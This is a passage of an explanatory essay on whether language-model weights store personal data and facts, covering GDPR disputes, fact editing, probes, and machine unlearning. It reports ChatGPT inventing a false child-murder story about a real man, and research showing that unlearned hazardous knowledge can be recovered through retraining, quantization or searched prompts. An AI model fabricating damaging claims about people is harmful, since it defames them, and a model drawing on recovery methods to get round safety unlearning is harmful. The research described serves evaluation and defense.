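The member states do want a new article on AI. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would let developers and operators of AI models process personal data without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on this basis, though its use for training is disputed. The privacy group noyb objects in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI". The article is not law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The article would not decide whether weights hold personal data. It would make that question less important for whether a company may keep a model, but the question would still matter to people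 who want their data corrected or erased.

### Correcting and erasing what a model outputs

In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to the complaint, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking other information about the person. Vischer suspected that the person was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, and asked GPT-4o when Schrems was born. The model gave four different days, all in October 1987, across three temperature settings and a second wording of the question. Vischer concludes that the model had stored a birth month and year for Schrems, correct or not, and was guessing the day.

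On this interpretation, the weights hold about 10 of the date's 15 bits, because choosing one day out of 31 takes about 5 bits. But when Vischer asked about "Maximilian Schrems", the model gave one day a fairly high probability. So the answer to whether the date is in the weights can depend on which form of a name the tester uses.

A stable answer also needs to be compared with a control. A model might consistently state that a man called Kowalski speaks Polish because it has learned about Polish surnames, without having stored anything about him. Asking the same question about invented people with similar names would expose this. A stable answer may also be wrong if the mistake was common in the training data.

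If the day is a guess, the developer has no stored day to erase. The developer can train the model to decline the question, or can filter the answer. To make the model give the right date, the developer would have to train it on that date or let the system look the date up. Correcting the weights could therefore leave them holding more personal data than before.

Changing a fact that a model has stored is also not straightforward. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) used an editing method to change the US president's surname from Trump to Macron in the model GPT-J. The model gave the new name in reply to the original prompt but still answered "Trump" when they reworded the question. Somebody who had asked for a correction could easily have believed that the developer had made it. Whether such methods delete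 a fact or only hide it is a separate technical question.

Even the right of access is hard to apply, because a developer can't look up a person in the weights. Nolte and colleagues suggest that developers query the model about the person under varied conditions, or let the person propose prompts, and report whatever the model consistently outputs. The developer would have to explain that complete extraction is impossible and that some of the answers may be invented. The procedure is in effect an extraction test run on request, and an empty result would not prove that the weights hold no data about the person.

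In March 2025, noyb filed a more serious complaint, about a Norwegian man who ChatGPT said had murdered two of his sons. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Under Hamburg's approach, he can demand that the chatbot's operator correct its output, but he has no claim over the model. Moerel and Storm object that this puts the duty on the wrong company when a business builds its chatbot on another company's closed model. Only the model's developer can retrain it, and in their view only the developer can block such answers effectively. If the weights are public, the business can add its own safeguards.

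Under the Board's approach, the false story is personal data too, and the man's rights may extend to the weights. But it is unclear what the developer would have to erase. The weights may contain a link between his name and the crime, or the model may have generated the story from general patterns in crime reporting. A filter on his name would stop the story in either case, and that might be all he wants.

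Regulators also try to prevent such errors before training starts. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) recommend that developers collect data from reliable sources, record when they collected it and check it before using it. Accurate training data makes a model less likely to store falsehoods, but it won't stop the model from guessing.

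### Orders to delete a model

If a developer has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, European regulators can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or make it erase part of the dataset. The EDPB says that if erasing part is impossible, regulators may order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. They can consider how serious the breach was, how much data it involved, what deletion would cost, and whether retraining would solve the problem.

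If the model still holds personal data when another company uses it, regulators will ask whether that company checked where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had already found a breach. If the developer can prove that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original breach does not affect whether running it is lawful. Hamburg applies this result to every language model, whereas the EDPB requires evidence for each one.

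The Board says that regulators keep their powers over the original training even when the model is anonymous, and those powers include ordering deletion. On that wording, a regulator could apparently order the deletion of a model that holds no personal data, but would struggle to show that the order was proportionate.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete models without having to decide what the models contain. In 2021, it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The commission based the order on how Everalbum had made the models, so the order is not evidence that the weights contained the photos.

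A deletion order is also of limited use once the weights are public. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that erases personal data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A developer that has published its model's weights usually won't know who has downloaded them.

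## Facts: reading them from the network and editing them

A model can have a fact without having any sentence that states it. For example, a language model can probably tell that the Eiffel Tower is further north than the Colosseum even if no document in its training data compares the two, because it has learned where each of them is. Reproducing a sentence doesn't show that a model has the fact either, since it may complete a famous sentence word for word and then get the same information wrong when asked for it in different words. So comparing outputs with an original text, which works for lyrics and novels, can't settle whether a model has a fact.

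People who say that a model "has" or "knows" a fact may mean any of three things:

- The information is *present*: a decoder can read it from the network's internals, and controls show that the decoder did not supply it.
- The model *uses* the information: changing it inside the network changes the output to match.
- The model uses the information *as knowledge*: it answers correctly across different wordings, draws conclusions from the fact, and revises those conclusions when somebody corrects the fact.

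A tourist who has memorised a Polish sentence about a museum's opening hours without understanding it can repeat it to other visitors. But the tourist can't use it as knowledge of the opening hours, and may still turn up on a day when the museum is closed.

### Tracing a fact to the weights

About two-thirds of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work as memories with keys and values. Leaving out constants, a layer computes

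FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here *x* is the layer's input, and *K* and *V* are two grids of weights. Each row of *K* is a key, and the matching row of *V* is its value. The layer multiplies the input by every key, the function *f* turns negative results into zero, and the layer adds up the values, each multiplied by its key's result. The keys are weights too, whereas in the two-number memory they came from outside.

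Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and found the 25 sentence openings that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students who read these openings found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the pattern was often a shared last word, such as "substitutes", and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. In the upper layers, the word a value made most probable matched the word that followed its key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses.

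However, a pattern such as "television shows" is not a fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every memory in it. A fact is therefore more likely to be spread across many memories than stored in one. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these memories with sparse autoencoders, a newer tool for splitting activations into recognisable features.

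To find out which parts of a network matter for a particular fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the same sentence three times. They call the method causal tracing:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
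3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one of the clean activations. If "Seattle" becomes more probable, that activation carried some of the missing information.

They averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that position, restoring the output of feed-forward layers brought back 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve what the model has stored about a subject as soon as its name is complete, and that attention layers then carry the result to the end of the sentence.

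If such a layer really is a memory, it should be possible to rewrite one entry. In the two-number memory, suppose we want the first key to return 7 instead of 5. The difference is 2, so we add 2 times the key, and the weights go from (11, −2) to (12.2, −0.4). The first key now returns 7.32 − 0.32 = 7, and the second still returns 9.76 + 0.24 = 10. Meng and colleagues' editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, does the same to one grid of weights *W* in a feed-forward layer:

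Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The key *k\** represents the subject, and the researchers compute it by averaging the activations for the subject's name after 50 short random openings. Λ is proportional to the difference between the new value that the layer should return and the one it returns now. A search program adjusts the new value until the model gives the new answer, while keeping the model's description of what kind of thing the subject is roughly the same. *C* records how the keys of ordinary text overlap, so that the edit disturbs other entries as little as possible. In the two-number memory the keys don't overlap, so *C* has no effect.

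"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME by inserting false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one practically every time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it preferred the true answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The edited model also wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine, although the edit mentioned neither. This is some evidence that the model used the inserted statement as knowledge, because it drew new (and false) conclusions from it.

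### Edits that work in the wrong place

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, completed correctly. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effects had almost no relationship with how well edits worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

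Nearly all of the ROME edits succeeded, so there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other aims, including erasing a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left more variation to explain, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

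An edit can change a network's answer by altering a place that never stored the original fact. Suppose a network has two memories in sequence and adds their answers together, and for a certain key the first returns 5 and the second returns 0. To get 7, we can change the first memory's answer to 7 or the second's to 2. The second edit works even though that memory never held the 5, which remains in the first memory. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact.

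A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can change the answer, but not that the fact was stored there or that the edit removed it. Whether an edit removes a fact is the central problem for machine unlearning. Tracing restores activations, so it finds where information passes through the network, which may not be where the weights supply it. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing informative about where information passes.

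### Facts that work in one direction

In September 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues published *The Reversal Curse*, which reports a failure that makes it hard to call a stored fact knowledge. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each worded 30 ways but always with the name and description in the same order. When the training sentences began with the description, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time. Given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences began with the name, the model never produced the right name from the description, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

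They found a similar pattern with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could identify the celebrity from those parents' names only 33% of the time. For instance, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, so the difficulty is with facts in the weights, not with the logic.

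Key-value storage would explain this. The two-number memory returns 5 for the key (0.6, 0.8), but you can't recover the key from the 5, because infinitely many keys return 5 and nothing in the weights marks the one we stored. ROME has the same limitation. Meng and colleagues note that changing how the model completes both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" requires two separate edits.

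Newer models do much better but still have the problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the article text leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two wordings in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. With reasoning, they still failed on 11–12%. The leading text may help a model guess, although the researchers selected facts that should be hard to guess from it.

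GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse questions about facts it had encoded. When it reasoned before answering, the gap narrowed from nine points to two. On multiple-choice questions, no model did worse in the reverse direction, and most did better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and one option is Oasis. A model can start from "Oasis", retrieve where the band played its first gig and check it against the question, using only the forward direction. Reasoning may help in the same way, by producing candidates that the model can check forwards.

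In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that could reverse facts after being trained to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence. On facts about invented celebrities, this training raised accuracy in the reverse direction from near zero to 86.4% in one model and 45.0% in another. Accuracy fell back to zero if the training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, so the training had to include predicting that name. The activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a linear probe could not reliably distinguish such pairs from pairs of different facts. The models seem to have stored two entries where a person would have one fact, although the entries may be linked in a more complicated way.

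Training data can have the same effect. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that showing a model both orders largely removes the problem. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50% by changing only the data. So a model that answers in both directions may have stored one fact or a separate entry for each direction, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

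### Edits without consequences

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change the country it is in, but not its height. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced tests for such knock-on effects and found that leading editing methods often failed to produce them. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes mixed results from one such edit. After researchers edited a model to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit that made Macron the US president in GPT-J did not hold even when the testers only reworded the question.

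These failures count against the edits more than against the facts the model learned in training. The training data probably mentioned many times that the tower is in France, so the model may have stored the country separately from the city, and editing the city would then leave the country unchanged. It would also be strange to judge a person's knowledge by what happened after a surgeon altered one memory. A fairer test of whether a fact can be corrected is to put the correction in the prompt, where models are much more flexible, as the reversal experiments showed.

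Developers who correct facts in the weights still need edits that have the right effects on related facts. Researchers were still working on this in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) appeared. Part of the difficulty may be that models are poor at combining facts internally. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists this weakness alongside the reversal curse and notes that writing out the steps helps.

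### Right answers that a model almost never gives

Information can also be present without reaching the output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this in three models with between seven and nine billion weights. They used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the right answer if it was missing, and paired every right answer with every wrong one. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which a scoring method puts the right answer above the wrong one:

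K = pairs in the right order / all pairs

They compared external and internal scores for candidate answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer, or of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe that reads activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. They trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't simply learn the answers.

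The internal score was higher than the best external score for every model and every kind of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma 2 and 14% for Meta's Llama 3. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and it never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second.

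On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when the model also had to give that answer a probability below 1%. This is more convincing because the probe was trained on right answers that the models gave readily, so a probe that had only learned to recognise probable answers would have given very low ranks to answers the model never generated.

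Some of the 9% may still be due to luck. The Volvo question had only two right and four wrong candidates, so a random ranking would put both right ones on top one time in 15. One could measure how much luck contributes by adding a wrong answer that the model had also never generated and counting how often the probe ranked it first.

These results also matter for privacy. A probe of this kind can only rank candidates that somebody supplies, but there are few enough possible birth dates to list them easily. Gekhman and colleagues did not test birth dates, but if the method worked on them, anyone who had downloaded the weights might be able to recover a date that the model never outputs.

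### Probes for truth

Other researchers have looked for an internal signal that marks any statement as true or false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) reviews several attempts. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and got high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This happened even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

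The probes may have learned to detect that "Paris" and "capital of France" go together, which they also do in "Paris is not the capital of France". Many other properties coincide with truth in a set of well-known facts, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. More data can rule out some of these properties, but it is hard to be sure that it has ruled out all of them.

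Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels, so that researchers wouldn't need to know the right answers. They trained probes to find a signal that is consistent across a sentence and its negation, so that if it marks one as probably true, it marks the other as probably false. But a signal that tracked what most Westerners believe would also be roughly consistent in this way, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes also failed on reworded negations.

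Probes may also fail on new subjects, or even on a new form of the same sentence. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating activations for true statements from those for false ones can differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. A model might have several signals for truth, each limited to certain kinds of statements, and no general one. If so, a probe trained on geography would be of little use for checking whether a model that interviews job applicants is giving its real reasons.

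Narrower probes have been more successful. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether, for example, square e4 held a black tile. When the researchers changed that activation to the one for a white tile, the network chose moves that suited a white tile. The network therefore used this information without any sentence about the board. However, the tile's position was in the activations, and the weights held a way of working it out.

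### When would a stored fact be a belief?

A person who knows a fact normally believes it, and philosophers disagree about what believing is. One tradition, associated with Jerry Fodor, treats a belief as an inner representation, roughly a sentence in the head that plays the right part in a person's thinking. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having enough of the dispositions that usually go with it, such as saying so when asked, acting on it and being surprised if it turns out to be false. Someone with only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing. Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as having that belief, and the same idea can be applied to a system's aims.

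Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. They argue that language models offer too little behaviour to interpret, since they have no clear preferences and cannot be paid for honest answers. This argument is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents, but access to the internals is still an advantage that we rarely have with people. On their account, an internal representation is more like a belief the better it meets four conditions:

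- *Accuracy*: it marks mostly true statements as true, on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rewordings of a statement.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding it works across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity mainly because it is useful to researchers. They accept that a model that tracked the truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could use the representation to check statements about a new subject. The accuracy requirement allows some false beliefs, because it concerns the representation's overall record.

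Chalmers wants researchers to identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to rain. A list of active concepts is not enough, because a model with "kill" and "humans" active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's goals and judgements as it works. Chalmers places current judgements in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights. A standing belief persists when it is not in use, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers also allows for attitudes in a looser sense, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature.

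According to Chalmers, most theories of what a state represents rely on the information it carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. Causal tracing tests almost exclusively how the system uses a state, while probes mainly test what information the state carries. Chalmers takes the fact that edits fail in the reverse direction as a sign that tracing has not found a robust representation of the fact.

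Applied to the hard examples, the accounts give roughly these answers to whether the model has the belief:

| Account | Can name Cruise's mother, but not her son | Puts the tower in Rome, without all the consequences | Ranks an answer first internally, but never gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner representation | Yes, but only one cue retrieves it | Yes, perhaps alongside the old belief | Only if the model can use it |
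| Disposition (Schwitzgebel) | In between | In between | Mostly no |
| Best prediction (Dennett) | Yes for questions about Cruise, no for questions about the mother | No single belief fits | No |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Depends on whether it marks both sentences as true | Weakly, for lack of coherence | Not until someone shows use |
| Chalmers | Its judgement varies with the prompt | Use, but no robust representation | Information, but use unproven |

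The case of Tom Cruise's mother is the least troubling. We usually say that people know a name if they can recall it with a hint, and reasoning can help GPT-5 recall the fact in a similar way. It would be more worrying if a model gave the fact when asked in one direction and contradicted it when asked in the other, because we couldn't safely predict what it would do next from either answer.

The accounts differ most on the hidden answer, and an experiment could narrow that difference. Researchers could strengthen the signal that the probe reads and check whether the model starts to answer "Volvo Buses", as the Othello network changed its moves. If it did, and the same change also corrected its answers to related questions about the bus, there would be little reason to deny that the model had the fact. If nothing changed, the probe would have found information that the network computes but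 does not use, and Dennett's account would look better than Fodor's.

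## Deleted or hidden? What machine unlearning reveals about storage

A developer who finds something unwanted in a finished model can seldom afford to train a new one, so researchers have looked for ways to change the existing weights instead. They call this machine unlearning, and they use the name for three different aims:

- *Exact unlearning*: the model is as if it had never seen certain data.
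- *Removal*: a piece of knowledge is gone from the weights, whichever data it came from.
- *Suppression*: the model no longer gives the knowledge in its answers.

Suppose a publisher objects to a developer training a model on its article about the World Health Organization (WHO), which gives the WHO's founding year as 1948. The developer could retrain the model from scratch without the article, which is called exact unlearning. But thousands of other documents give the same year, so the new model would still learn it and output it when asked. Training the old model to decline questions about the WHO would instead be suppression, and the year may still be in the weights.

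*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns against expecting one method to serve all these purposes. Researchers often describe retraining without the unwanted data as the "gold standard", but it guarantees nothing about the model's outputs. A model trained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw something that looks like him.

Removing a passage from the training data doesn't always stop a model from completing it word for word. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers collected passages that a model could complete this way, deleted every stretch of training data that shared a short run of tokens with them, and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed some of the passages.

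### Why developers can't just subtract the data

In the two-number memory, we could delete a pair by subtracting what it had added, but only because the keys were perpendicular. Suppose we train the memory on the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value 5, which gives the weights (3, 4), and then on the key (1, 0) with the value 7. The memory already returns 3 for the second key, so gradient descent adds only the missing 4, and the weights become (7, 4). Subtracting (3, 4) to delete the first pair leaves (4, 0), which returns 4 for the second key. A memory trained only on the second pair would have the weights (7, 0) and return 7.

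The first pair affected what the memory learned from the second. In a large model, every training step likewise depends on all the steps before it. Developers can reduce the computation that exact unlearning takes by organising training so that they only have to redo part of it. Approximate methods come with a proof that the changed model is similar to a retrained one, but Bogen and colleagues note that researchers designed nearly all of them for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "cat" or "dog".

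The right to erasure inspired much of this work. For large language models, though, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining as computationally infeasible, so researchers have no retrained model to compare with and rely on indirect measures. Most methods for these models aim to remove or suppress information, and it is often unclear which they achieve.

### How the common methods work

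Most methods use two sets of examples. The forget set covers the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set covers what the model should keep. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on the retain set, by minimising

L = −L_forget + L_retain

where each L on the right is the model's prediction error on that set. This combination is called gradient difference.

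*Refusal-style training* teaches the model to prefer a refusal, or any other answer, to the unwanted one. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) pushes the activations in certain layers towards a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set, so later layers receive little usable information. On the retain set, it keeps the activations close to those of the original model.

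Any of these objectives can be met by suppressing the knowledge without removing it, and sometimes even the suppression is incomplete. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that was supposed to forget which language an author writes in. The probability score for the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model's reply still contained the word "English".

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a model to respond as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books, and by their own measure of familiarity it had largely forgotten them. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that the fine-tuned model answered questions about the books roughly as well as the original and represented the knowledge internally to a similar degree. It had also unintentionally lost some knowledge of related subjects.

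### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. If the right answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, would the weights after unlearning be predictably different? If not, they contain no information about the answer. With *Y* as the right answer, θ as the weights before unlearning and *U* as the unlearning method, the condition is

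I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where *I* is mutual information. It applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. The condition can't be checked directly in a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a retraining test:

1. They choose facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another, such as that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980.
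2. They apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. They split the facts at random into a set *T* and a set *V*, and retrain the model on *T*.
4. They test it on *V*.

Older tests retrained the model on the forgotten facts themselves and measured how quickly it recovered them. Quick recovery was hard to interpret because the retraining had supplied the answers. Here, if Pac-Man's release date is in *V*, retraining on *T* doesn't supply it. But if unlearning taught the model to withhold dates in general, retraining on the dates in *T* may also undo this for the dates in *V*.

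Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 multiple-choice questions in *T* and 157 in *V*. They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Three datasets covered knowledge from the model's original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge, and questions from WMDP, a proxy benchmark for dangerous knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons and hacking. Their main results are for unlearned models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on knowledge they were meant to keep.

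Gradient difference and RMU clearly lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and retraining on *T* brought most of it back. For all three methods and datasets, accuracy on *V* recovered to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because guessing among four answers already gives 25%. If the original model scores 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 70.4%, which is still about 83% of the way from guessing to the original. Applying RMU more forcefully to the years dataset cut accuracy to 25% on the knowledge the model was meant to keep, but retraining still brought back the forgotten years.

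The fourth dataset consisted of invented people with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Because the years were random, retraining on some of them could hardly teach the model the others. As a check, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of the years, and its best score was 31.2%. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers seem to have worked on this dataset, with recovery rates below 35%, but the rate was still high for RMU.

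An earlier version of the paper reported recovery here too, but a reviewer's question led to the discovery that some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the result changed once Deeb and Roger fixed this. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that train a model on invented facts and then try to remove them overstate how well unlearning works, although a single dataset is limited evidence.

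They also tried the test on a model in which the facts were certain to remain after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, while accuracy on other birthdays stayed at 82%. Because the first half had not changed, unlearning must have hidden the facts without deleting them. Retraining on *T* brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

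The test is less informative when retraining on *T* doesn't recover any other facts, because a model could hide each fact separately, and retraining would then uncover only the facts in *T*. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because learning one part of the skill helps with the rest.

### Traces in the weights

Quantization means rounding a model's weights so they take up less space. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues reporting that quantization can undo unlearning. If unlearning has moved a weight from 11 to 10.8, for example, rounding to whole numbers moves it back to 11. This is strong evidence that unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than deleted it, since a model can't learn anything about biology or Harry Potter from rounding.

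Other researchers have compared the weights before and after unlearning. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* identifies hundreds of "concept vectors", groups of weights that each encode one concept, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these weights and instead mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge. As with edited facts, this shows that the model relies on those weights, but some of the knowledge may also be stored elsewhere.

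Large models are hard to read, so Kodama and colleagues trained two-layer networks small enough to read completely. The networks learned to recognise when a logical formula is true. Each formula had several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and each clause appeared as a visible pattern in the first layer's weights. The researchers then erased one clause until the network never recognised it, and retrained the network for up to 60 passes through the data.

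They compared gradient ascent with two other methods. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network on the clause, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the erased clause. In the table, a distance of 0 means the weights for the clause point in the same direction as before, and 1 means the two directions are unrelated.

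| Method | Distance from the original clause weights | Passes to relearn the clause from examples of it | Networks that recovered it from other clauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

These figures are for formulas in which no two clauses share an input, so the other clauses gave no information about the erased one. The first two methods had barely changed the weights that encoded it. When the clause returned, the weights moved almost exactly along the line they had followed during erasure, which random drift would be unlikely to produce. Networks this small may not behave like language models, but they show that a network can completely stop recognising something while the pattern for it remains in the weights.

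The distilled networks also failed to relearn the clause from the full dataset, which contained examples of it. Kodama and colleagues suggest that these networks had organised themselves around the other clauses and had little room for another. A network can therefore relearn slowly for reasons other than a lack of stored knowledge.

### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many recovery results prove less than they seem to. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on questions about some of the invented authors in a benchmark, and its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors. Phi-1.5 came out before the benchmark, so the gain can't have come from stored facts about those authors. The model had presumably learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written.

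The same thing could have happened in some of Deeb and Roger's tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Retraining on multiple-choice questions could teach a model this strategy. That strategy can't explain the results on twentieth-century events, where every answer is a four-digit year, and the birthday check suggests that such questions contain few clues to their answers. A model trained without the facts would be a better control for the other datasets too, but Deeb and Roger didn't have one.

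Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to prompts found by a search program. One such prompt got an unlearned model to answer nearly 55% of just under 1,300 biology questions correctly. The prompt was 100 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, so it could carry about 1,500 bits. They estimate that the correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits. Allowing for the 25% that guessing would get right, about 380 bits would be enough, so the prompt could easily have held the answers.

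But the program had optimised the prompt on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how the prompt could have picked up the answers to the rest. The search also steered the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original, which could have passed some information into the prompt. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues showed that a prompt optimised on a model that had memorised the test raised another model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the prompt carried knowledge over, although it may just have made the second model better at multiple-choice questions.

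The objection about answer formats is harder to dismiss. With a prompt found by search, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Retraining also restored multiple-choice performance more than written answers, especially after one kind of refusal-style training. A model that can pick the right answer from four may not be able to write it, so a developer worried about misuse should test both.

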